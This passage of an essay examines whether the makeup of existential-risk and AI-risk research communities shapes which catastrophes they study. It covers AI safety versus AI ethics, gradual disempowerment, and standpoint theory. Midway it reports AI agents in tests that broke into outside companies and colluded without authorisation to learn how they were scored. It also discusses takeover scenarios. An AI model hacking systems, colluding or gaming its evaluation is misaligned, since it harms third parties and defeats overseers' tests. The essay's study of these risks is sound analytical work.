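The number of people already working on a risk matters too. Suppose ten thousand researchers study climate change and a hundred study another danger that is a tenth as bad. The smaller danger has a tenth of the importance but a hundredth of the researchers, so one more researcher may well do more good there. This reasoning justifies a small field in giving climate change low priority only if the ten thousand are covering its worst outcomes. If they study mostly moderate warming, the worst outcomes may have very few researchers, and the existential-risk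 field would be an obvious source of more.

Together, these points make it easy to defend giving ordinary climate research low priority, but much harder to defend doing the same for research on extreme climate outcomes. The dispute is also a weak example of people overlooking a risk, since Ord discusses climate change at length and Kemp worked at one of the field's main institutes when he wrote *Climate Endgame*. If the field has a blind spot here, it is that it dismisses a danger everyone knows about.

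### Blind spot or defensible priority?

A researcher could test this by comparing four groups: longtermist and non-longtermist existential-risk researchers, and longtermists and non-longtermists trained in ecology or climate science. This would separate the effect of ethics from the effect of working in existential-risk research, which the present evidence can't do.

Each person would first name possible catastrophes alone, without seeing a prepared list. Everyone would then read the same evidence about the same hazards and privately judge, for each one, how likely it is to kill a given number of people, how much future lives should count, and how much useful work others are already doing. Finally, they would divide an imaginary research budget between the hazards.

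The researcher could recalculate each group's budget using another group's answers. If AI stayed first whatever weight people gave to future lives, its priority would not depend on longtermism. If the existential-risk researchers gave extreme climate change less money only because they thought it less likely, the disagreement would be about evidence that both sides could examine. But if they agreed with the others on all three answers and still left extreme climate change out of the budget, they would have no stated reason for the omission, and it would be reasonable to suspect a blind spot.

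People with similar training may also share a mistaken probability estimate, which would make a blind spot look like a considered judgement. So the groups should exchange their reasons and then answer again. A low estimate is easier to defend if people with different training accept the reasons for it than if it depends on an assumption that only the field's own members find obvious, such as that civilisation would always recover from a famine.

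A large funder could run a more realistic test by sending the same grant proposals to its usual reviewers and to a mixed panel, then comparing which hazards each group would fund research on. This would show whether a panel's make-up affects its choice of hazards, but not which panel chose better, because the catastrophes have not happened.

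## Has the make-up of AI risk communities shaped which AI dangers they study?

Most researchers who study AI's dangers belong to one of two communities, and each has been slow to study dangers the other was already studying. People in AI safety worry mainly that advanced systems will escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. People in AI ethics study discrimination, surveillance, bad working conditions and the concentration of power in a few companies. Training, outlook and funding explain a good part of the difference. The main comparisons of the two literatures don't cover gender or nationality, so little is known about their effect.

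### Two explanations of one failure

Suppose an employer's AI for sorting job applications rejects most of the women. A safety researcher would probably say the designers gave the system the wrong goal, such as imitating past hiring decisions. An ethics researcher would ask why the firm had hired so few women before, who decided to automate the sorting, and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this difference to the communities' origins. AI safety began with philosophical work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines more intelligent than people, and effective altruism strongly influenced the field. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

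Ethics researchers often complain that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that they can't tell from a demand for "justice" what to change in a model. The ethics researchers' complaint is hard to test, but safety research has not displaced ethics research at the twelve conferences Roytburg and Miller studied, where they found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety between 2020 and 2025.

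### How AI safety recruits and publishes

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examine four of the AI safety community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time, and at every stage she meets people who have read the same things.

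Correlated errors could arise this way, since a mistake in the shared reading would reach everyone. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, where students also share teachers, conferences and reading lists.

Money and friendship also tie the safety community together, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Many researchers and funders live and work in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco area. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at the usual conferences. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

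Another, better reason is that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But when researchers bypass conferences, fewer strangers check their work. Some researchers in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing existing methods. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes from inside the same network.

### How rarely do the two communities work together?

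Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from safety, and each author by the scores of their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, either safety or ethics. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about 50%.

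Part of that gap comes from the method. Two people who write a paper together both receive its score, which pushes them towards the same label. An ethics researcher who writes one paper on fairness and then three with a safety team will look like a safety researcher, and her work with the team will count as collaboration within one community. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't solve the problem because it also breaks the link between co-authors' labels. The fields also overlap considerably in their data, where 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both.

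They also argue that contact between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so it mostly reflects a few people having very many co-authors. A stronger finding is that chains of five or fewer steps linked only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels. The communities are separate, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

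### Which dangers does each study?

The best comparison of the two lists is Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and labelled each paper with up to three risks. The table gives examples of what they found.

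| Almost only in ethics papers | Almost only in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|
| Software that manages workers | Tampering with the signal that rewards a system | Systems nobody can explain |
| No way to appeal an automated decision | Systems that improve themselves | Unreliable tests of ability |
| Unequal environmental harm | Collusion between AI agents | Weak governance |
| Collecting data without consent | Written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer | Malicious use |

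The communities also look for problems in different ways. Ethics researchers often consult the people a system will affect, but safety researchers rarely do. A safety team could therefore miss a danger that is obvious to a warehouse worker managed by software, just as the factory managers in the earlier example missed the dizziness in the tank. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which ethics researchers do not yet do, so an ethics team would be less likely to catch a model planning to cheat on a test.

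Some of the differences come from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers. Their "ethics" papers are those accepted at two conferences, and their sample leaves out blog posts, where a lot of safety work appears. The gap may also be closing. Safety abstracts have become more similar to ethics abstracts over the years, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts more alike.

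*AI Safety for Everyone*, an earlier review by the same pair (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), disputes the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. They searched for papers on AI containing words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", added some influential preprints, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as wrongly labelled images. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

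That shows many engineers who work on reliable AI are not thinking about extinction. It is weaker evidence about the community that Ahmed and colleagues described, because the review ended in November 2023 and covered mainly peer-reviewed work. The review also includes a good deal of ordinary statistics because of the word "robust". The eight types are nearly all technical faults, so researchers can study all eight and still overlook workers and rejected applicants.

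*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition that counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Research on biased hiring would then be safety research. The paper argues that this definition is appealing but conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

### Sudden takeover or slow erosion

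The safety community's best-known scenario is a sudden takeover, in which a very capable system pursuing some goal removes people because they are in its way. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse.

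Suppose, using invented figures, that a society faces ten serious shocks in a century and has a 99% chance of surviving each, which gives it about a 90% chance of surviving them all. If AI-generated propaganda, cyberattacks and unemployment gradually reduced the chance of surviving each shock to 80%, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 11%. No single disruption would look like an existential risk, and AI might not cause the final shock.

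Ethics researchers already study most of the smaller disruptions in this account. Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons why few people had connected them with extinction. Early work on existential risk used models of a single agent pursuing a reward, which leave out banks, newspapers and elections. Its leading writers also often held views, such as longtermism, that many ethics researchers found irrelevant or objectionable. Definitions may also have contributed. Toby Ord, for example, wrote that by a catastrophe he meant "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

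*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without a collapse or a hostile AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI systems take over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them. Each step may seem sensible to whoever takes it, since a firm that refuses to automate loses business to one that does.

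This idea came partly from inside the safety community. Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class as a safety organisation. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had made a similar argument in 2019 on one of the community's forums, writing that people might gradually lose control by relying on systems that pursued easily measured goals. In interviews with 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a takeover was the most common scenario, but some experts questioned its assumptions.

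But Kulveit and colleagues also say they are generalising earlier work, including a 2018 paper on AI and inequality by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Kasirzadeh works across both communities and is hard to place in either. So the community had noticed the danger of slow erosion, but gave it little weight until several people, some trained in other subjects, worked out how it might happen.

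Since then the idea has spread quickly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate route to catastrophe, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic necessities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. The takeover scenario usually depends on rapid progress too, so this objection is no reason to prefer it to gradual disempowerment.

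### Companion chatbots

Neither the AI ethics community nor the AI safety community fully covered the harm from chatbots that act as friends or partners. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's taxonomy, emotional over-reliance on AI is an ethics topic, while sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a safety topic. A lonely person who talks for months to a chatbot that agrees with everything is exposed to both risks.

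Each community identified half of the problem fairly early. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed the social risks of language models and warned that people might trust a system too much if it seemed human. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic measured sycophancy in language models but treated it mainly as a sign that training had gone wrong. The same year Linnea Laestadius and other researchers, several of them in public health, described emotional dependence among users of the companion chatbot Replika, based on the users' online posts.

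By July 2026 a United Nations panel had linked sycophantic behaviour to severe mental-health incidents and several deaths, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. These dates suggest that outsiders noticed the technology's effect on users at least as early as either community did. But a few publications can't show when a whole community began to take a danger seriously. Companion chatbots also had far fewer users in 2022, so giving them low priority may have been reasonable then.

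### When systems ignored their instructions

The AI safety community's own record is the best evidence against the claim that uniform groups overlook dangers. A small group of people with similar reading, friends and funders warned for two decades that AI systems might act against their makers' intentions. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics regarded this work as "very fringe".

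In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced systems, investigated and reported in August that many of the agents had worked together without authorisation, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

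The general worry is older than the community. Kasirzadeh traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the mathematicians Alan Turing in 1950 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. Safety researchers turned it into problems that people could work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a high score. Breaking into a company to learn how a test is scored is close to this. Collusion between agents is another hazard that appears almost only in safety papers, so a field of only ethics researchers would probably have been less prepared for the events of July.

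Being close-knit may even have helped AI risk communities. Like the less connected clinicians in Zollman's model, people who mostly met one another could keep studying an idea that others laughed at.

The community may see what it expects in this evidence. Transformer quotes researchers who warn that people concerned about AI may "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours", because a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers on the subject. METR also has close ties to the laboratories and to the community's funders. But Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the evidence for this incident doesn't depend on a safety researcher's reading of what a model meant.

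The incidents show, as the community claimed, that capable systems can do serious things nobody asked for and can cooperate in doing them. They are weaker evidence for its claims that such systems will seek power for its own sake or cause human extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will try to take control, and that incidents like these are 90% likely if it will and 60% likely if it won't, because ordinary reward hacking would also produce them. The incidents should raise her estimate only to about 14%.

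A fair assessment of the community's record would also count its false alarms. A correct warning about one danger does not show that the community chose well among all dangers. The UN panel linked deaths to sycophancy, which safety researchers had studied mainly as a technical fault. The record supports the decision to work on loss of control when almost nobody else would, but not the treatment of other dangers as less important.

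### Panels built for breadth

Two newer initiatives try to cover the concerns of both communities. About a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worked on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated its advisory panel. Its outside reviewers included AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's Zhipu, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which work on the social effects of technology.

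The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* reports that the General Assembly appointed them for three years after three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and describes the members as multidisciplinary, geographically diverse and gender-balanced. In the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres makes the usual argument for such a panel, which is that no country, company or field of research can see the full picture alone.

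Both bodies list more hazards than the companies consider when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The UN panel's preliminary report covers security as well as jobs, the environment, human rights, democracy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has sections on bias, labour markets, privacy and market concentration, although Roytburg and Miller say the report largely neglects bias.

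The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because their frameworks list only dangers severe enough to delay or stop a release, and the companies handle bias and privacy under other rules. The panels' lists may also be longer for reasons other than diversity. The UN gave its panel a broad mandate, and 40 safety researchers with the same instructions would also have had to write about jobs and children.

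A long list of dangers also doesn't tell a government which to deal with first. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the UN report presents a consensus and acknowledges disagreement only by noting that no member endorses every point. The forty members come from different fields and regions and must have disagreed about a good deal. Readers who can't see where they disagreed lose much of the benefit of that diversity.

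Tucker and colleagues also point out that the UN panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but bases many of its claims about what AI can do on developers' evidence. If that evidence is wrong, members from every region will make the same mistake. The panel and the *International AI Safety Report* also check each other less well than they could, because Bengio, who led the report, co-chairs the panel.

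## Can anyone have a standpoint on a catastrophe that has never happened?

People can have a useful standpoint on parts of a catastrophe that has never happened, especially how it would spread through a society and how institutions would respond. They are much less likely to have one on whether it will start. The UN's AI panel has members from every region, but some of the dangers it considers have never happened anywhere, so it is fair to ask what anyone's experience could add.

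### The objection and its premises

Standpoint theorists usually trace the epistemic advantage of marginalised people to their experience. The objection runs:

1. An epistemic advantage comes from experience of a social system.
2. That experience gives an advantage only about kinds of events that people have been through.
3. Nobody has been through human extinction or an unprecedented technological disaster.
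4. So nobody has an epistemic advantage about either.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the second premise, which is easy to leave out. It is also the weakest premise, because the same reasoning would disqualify experts. The Berkeley physicists had never seen the atmosphere catch fire, but they could still assess the danger. Anyone who understands the parts of a new event can say something about the whole, and some of those parts may be social.

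Some Indigenous writers instead reject the third premise, because their peoples have already lived through the end of a world. One can also reject the first premise by appealing to motive, since someone who expects to be harmed may search harder for a danger without having any special experience of it. Wu's model of ignored groups doesn't require the first premise either, but it needs a steady supply of results.

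### An engineered pandemic in five stages

A catastrophe has a trigger, spreads, harms the people who are vulnerable to it and meets some response, and the survivors may then recover. In an engineered pandemic, the trigger might be a virus altered to pass more easily between people, and only technical knowledge can establish which alterations would work. But accidental releases have partly social causes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, reportedly because workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. A maintenance worker may know how often such lapses happen in a laboratory whose written rules forbid them.

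As the virus spreads, epidemiologists can estimate how infectious it is, but people without sick pay know better who will stay at home. In an invented example, each infected person infects three others while carrying on as normal, and an average of 0.5 while isolating. If 90% isolate, each case leads to 0.75 new ones (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3), and 1,000 cases shrink to about 56 after ten rounds of infection. If only 60% can afford to isolate, each case leads to 1.5 new ones, and the tenth round has about 58,000 cases. A planner with a perfect model of the virus could easily assume 90% when the true figure is 60%. A survey would correct the mistake, so the planner mainly needs a low-paid worker to point out that the question matters.

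Clinical studies can show which ages and illnesses make infection more deadly. They are less likely to reveal that a man who uses a ventilator at home depends on one care assistant, and that her falling ill would endanger him even if he never caught the virus.

Responding to a pandemic requires vaccines and tests, which only specialists can design. Whether people use them depends partly on how officials have treated them before. Migrants who fear that a clinic will report them to the immigration authorities may stay away, and they know this before the health ministry does. Recovery would need engineers who can restart power stations and water treatment, and also people who are used to living without electricity or treated water.

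Much of this knowledge comes from a job or an illness and has little to do with oppression. Like the case of the Cumbrian farmers, it is a reason to include people with relevant experience, whether or not they are marginalised.

### A hazard with almost no social content

If this division is right, lived experience should matter less when a hazard has less social content. Physics accidents are a good test. Some people have worried that a particle accelerator could tip empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. There would be no warning, everyone would be equally vulnerable, and no response or recovery would be possible.

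That leaves only the trigger, and the best evidence about it is physical. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than any accelerator can produce, have struck planets and stars for billions of years without setting off such a change. Being poor or colonised gives nobody an advantage in assessing that argument. The only social question is whether the physicists who assess the danger also want the experiment to go ahead. Someone who has watched a company vouch for the safety of its own factory has good reason to ask for independent reviewers, but that experience bears only on how far to trust the calculation, not on the physics itself.

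An AI system that escaped human control would fall between the pandemic and the physics accident. In *We Have to Include Everyone*, a chapter on disability and existential risk, Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023) suggest that the people who best understand AI's downsides may be prisoners, or people in wars where armies have used autonomous weapons. These people may well know how officials behave when a machine makes a decision that nobody can appeal. That knowledge helps predict whether an organisation would ignore warnings about a system, but not whether a more capable system would deceive its testers.

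### Peoples whose world has already ended

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte denies that climate catastrophe is wholly new. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, he argues that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Colonialism has put them through much of what other people fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and loss of culture. In the nineteenth century, for example, some Potawatomi had to move from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were different.

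Whyte (2020), in *Against Crisis Epistemology*, criticises treating the present as unprecedented and urgent. People who think a problem is unprecedented may ignore lessons from the past. In Whyte's example, the United States has been resettling Indigenous communities since at least the nineteenth century, and those communities learned a good deal about what goes wrong. This history is overlooked in the claim that the country is resettling Indigenous communities for the first time because of coastal erosion.

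People who think a problem is urgent may accept harm to others in order to act fast. In the 1990s a Dutch foundation and Uganda's wildlife authority planted eucalyptus on Mount Elgon to offset emissions from Dutch power companies. According to a report that Whyte quotes, the authority had violently driven out the Benet people who lived there, and park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. An assessment that counted only carbon would leave out the evictions and the killings.

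Whyte prefers what he calls an epistemology of coordination, in which people judge a society's ability to respond to change by its relationships of care, consent and reciprocity. When American policy moved many Indigenous families to cities in the mid-twentieth century, women known as urban clan mothers led households that gave newcomers food and a place to stay and kept them in touch with their homelands. A city preparing for a pandemic could learn from these households.

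Whyte admits that such relationships take time to build, and some hazards leave no time. If the number of infections doubles every three days, it grows about a thousandfold in a month. His argument therefore gives good reason to build trust before a disaster, but little reason to act slowly once one has begun. It also applies mainly to vulnerability and response, since the experience of forced removal doesn't help anyone predict whether an altered virus will spread.

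Indigenous observers may notice some dangers early. In an episode of the Ethox Centre's podcast *After the End* (2026), a Diné and Apache health researcher says that Inuit people saw the Arctic changing decades ago. They also noticed that the sun had shifted in the sky, and suspected that the Earth's axis had moved. Layers of warm and cold air can bend light enough to change where a low sun appears, so they may have seen a real change in the sun's apparent position but mistaken its cause.

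In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) argue that popular writing on extinction and global catastrophe is really about securing white futures. If they are right, its writers may well neglect disasters that mainly threaten other people. But a writer's motives don't settle whether a forecast is accurate. Someone who cared only about his own neighbours could still correctly warn of an asteroid large enough to kill everyone.

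One of their targets was the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested in 2008 that refuges include people with hunter-gatherer skills, to help humanity survive a collapse. In *Bizarre Accusations*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that they had read this as a plan for slavery, when the natural reading was that someone would hire such people as guides. That does seem the more natural reading. His proposal also assumes that hunter-gatherers know things about recovery that engineers don't, which would be a reason to involve them in designing the refuge as well as in finding food.

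Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, separates visions of the end of the world by who holds them. He defends the visions of oppressed people because they can clarify how the present order confines those people, and criticises the visions of powerful people for hiding the choices the powerful still have. He connects this with standpoint theory and accepts that the knowledge oppressed people gain from their position is incomplete. That knowledge is also mainly about existing society, so it is a stronger reason to expect an advantage in judging who would suffer in a catastrophe than in judging how likely one is.

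### Is the collapse of one society like the collapse of all?

Colonisation resembles an unprecedented catastrophe in some ways. In both cases, people may lose their food supply, their leaders and the elders who remember how to do things, and have to rebuild with whatever is left. The history of colonised peoples is some of the best evidence about which customs and institutions survive such losses.

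The main difference is that when a single society collapses, other societies remain. Some Anishinaabe people, a group of nations that includes the Potawatomi, found asylum in Canada, and the Menominee of the Great Lakes kept going partly by selling timber from a carefully managed forest. After a global collapse, survivors might have nowhere to flee and nobody to trade with. On the other hand, outsiders had caused these earlier collapses and then stayed, taking land and breaking up families. Survivors of a global disaster might have no occupier, so in that respect they could recover more easily.

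Survivors' accounts are also subject to selection bias. The researcher on the Ethox Centre podcast says of Indigenous peoples that "we will always be here", which is an admirable statement of resolve but a weak forecast. If 100 societies had suffered a catastrophe and only 30 had survived, all 30 could truthfully say that they had found a way through. Nobody could ask the other 70, and after human extinction there would be no survivors to ask.

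Experience of collapse may still be relevant to extinction. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, restates the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Out of eight billion people, the first would leave 80 million alive, while the second would leave no one to have later generations. Whether the 80 million eventually died out too would depend partly on whether scattered survivors could feed themselves and cooperate, and peoples who have rebuilt after a collapse know more about that than most planners do.

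### What disabled people know about failing systems

Sheri Wells-Jensen, who is blind, watched school drama students improvise a scene in which a blind person and a companion are caught in a house fire. In every version the blind character was rescued or led out, and never helped anyone else. Yet a fire can cut the power and fill a house with smoke, and a blind person, who is used to moving around without sight, might then be the best guide.

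Wells-Jensen and Beard argue more generally that disabled people are often experts in adapting to barriers. Their argument concerns response and recovery, and it depends partly on sample size. Most people don't discover that a building's backup lift is broken until they need it in an emergency. A wheelchair user who finds a lift broken twice a month will have seen 240 failures in ten years, and will know how long repairs take and whether the promised alternative exists. Her experience is evidence about how the building would cope with a disaster, even though she has never been in one.

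Experience of everyday failures is limited evidence about a global catastrophe, because everyday failures happen one at a time. Someone who finds a lift broken can still ring a repair company, which may not exist after a global catastrophe. People with different disabilities also learn different things. A blind person, for example, may never have noticed that a public warning depends on a siren that deaf people can't hear. Wells-Jensen and Beard suspect that disabled people are more likely to have the traits of good forecasters, such as open-mindedness, but they know of no research on this.

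They also point out that during the Covid-19 pandemic people talked far more about protecting older people than about what older people knew, although they were the most likely to have lived through similar outbreaks.

A catastrophe would leave many more people disabled. Wells-Jensen and Beard cite a rule of thumb that natural disasters injure about three times as many people as they kill, and wars about nine times as many. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity might therefore injure between a third of the survivors and all of them. The real ratios vary widely, and figures from earthquakes and wars are a poor guide to a pandemic. But if even a third of survivors were injured, it would help to have water plants with controls that people could work by touch or from a wheelchair.

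### Would the first victims look harder?

People who live beside a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses have a strong motive to find out what could go wrong. They may read inspection reports that other people ignore. This could give them an advantage in recognizing risks even if they have never experienced an outbreak, provided they can get the reports and have time to read them.

Neighbours who examine more of a laboratory's incidents than an official does are more likely to find a real leak, but they will also raise more false alarms. If one in twenty harmless incidents looks dangerous to anyone who examines it, neighbours who examine 100 will find five that worry them, while an official who examines 20 will find one. If the neighbours judge the laboratory by how many alarming incidents they have found, they will overestimate the danger. They should therefore help to look for problems,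 and someone with less at stake should help to check what they find.

People who seem to overestimate a risk may also be acting reasonably because they have more to lose. If a family would lose one unit by leaving home for a week and 50 by staying through an outbreak, they should leave when the chance of an outbreak is above 2%. A family with a sick child who would lose 200 by staying should leave when it is above 0.5%. If both families put the chance at 1%, the second should leave and the first should stay. An official who saw only who had left might wrongly conclude that the second family was panicking.

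The argument from motive works best for disasters that hurt some people before others. If a hazard would kill everyone at once, nobody has a special motive to look for it. Poor people may have less reason than rich people to study a remote danger, since they face more pressing ones.

### Can someone speak for future people?

People who will be born in the next century have a strong interest in whether humanity survives, but they cannot express it. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016 to look after such interests. According to the achievement thesis, holding a standpoint requires shared critical reflection, and whether a proxy like the commissioner can hold one depends on how that thesis is interpreted.

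If Harding and Tilton are right that outsiders can achieve a standpoint, not having been born in 2150 doesn't by itself rule anyone out. A proxy for future people can study how present institutions favour those who can vote and buy things now, and how that affects which risks governments take. But a standpoint is supposed to come from shared reflection. A man working towards a feminist standpoint can listen to women, who can tell him when he is wrong, but nobody from 2150 can correct the proxy.

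Whyte describes a practice, "counterfactual dialogue", that might partly make up for this. People ask how their ancestors and descendants would interpret the present situation and what they would advise, knowing that the answers are speculative. He suggests that descendants would care more about having trusting relationships and political leadership than about keeping every tradition exactly as it was. The practice may help people notice considerations they would otherwise miss. But a transhumanist could hold the same kind of dialogue and conclude that descendants want to settle other planets, and the method gives no way to tell which of them is right.

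Proxies could at least learn from past mistakes, because people alive now were future people when earlier decisions were made. In the 1950s the Dalles Dam flooded Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery in Oregon. Whyte recounts that a senator thanked the people who lost it for their "great donation". Their grandchildren can say what the planners overlooked, and a commissioner who studied enough such cases might learn what proxies tend to get wrong. Children are another partial substitute, since someone born in 2020 will be 80 in 2100.

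Neither remedy works fully for extinction. A proxy who warns about nuclear waste can try to imagine the experience of the people who will have to live with it, but if a warning about extinction comes true, the future people its proxy speaks for will never exist and will have no experience to imagine. The proxy can still make the ethical argument that their lives would be worth having, but calling that argument a standpoint adds nothing to it.

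### Predicting a catastrophe and deciding what counts as one

Even a perfect forecast would not settle which outcomes count as catastrophes. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that it is not completely clear what makes an event an existential catastrophe. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition is unnecessarily strict and treats the great violence of the past as a lesser class of event. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, an essay from within the climate justice movement, argues that today's global civilisation was built on the destruction of others.

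These objections don't change any probability estimate. Bostrom could accept that colonisation ended many worlds and still want a separate word for an event that nobody survives. The word matters because funders use it to set priorities, and work on a loss outside the definition may get no money.

Suppose the rising sea will flood an island of 10,000 people, all of whom can move abroad. Oceanographers can predict when this will happen better than most islanders can. The islanders know better what would be lost, such as a language that children speak only there. Like the families downwind of the 1945 nuclear test, they also have a claim to be heard because they would bear the loss. But this doesn't entitle them to decide alone how much the rest of the world should spend on preventing the flood, since other people face losses too.

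Cremer and Kemp propose studying catastrophes separately from the ethical questions of whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good. This would stop a research group from building its own ideals into its definition of catastrophe. The separation can't be complete, though, because researchers have to decide what to measure. If they count only deaths, their data will show no victims of the island's flooding. They should ask the islanders what to count before collecting data.
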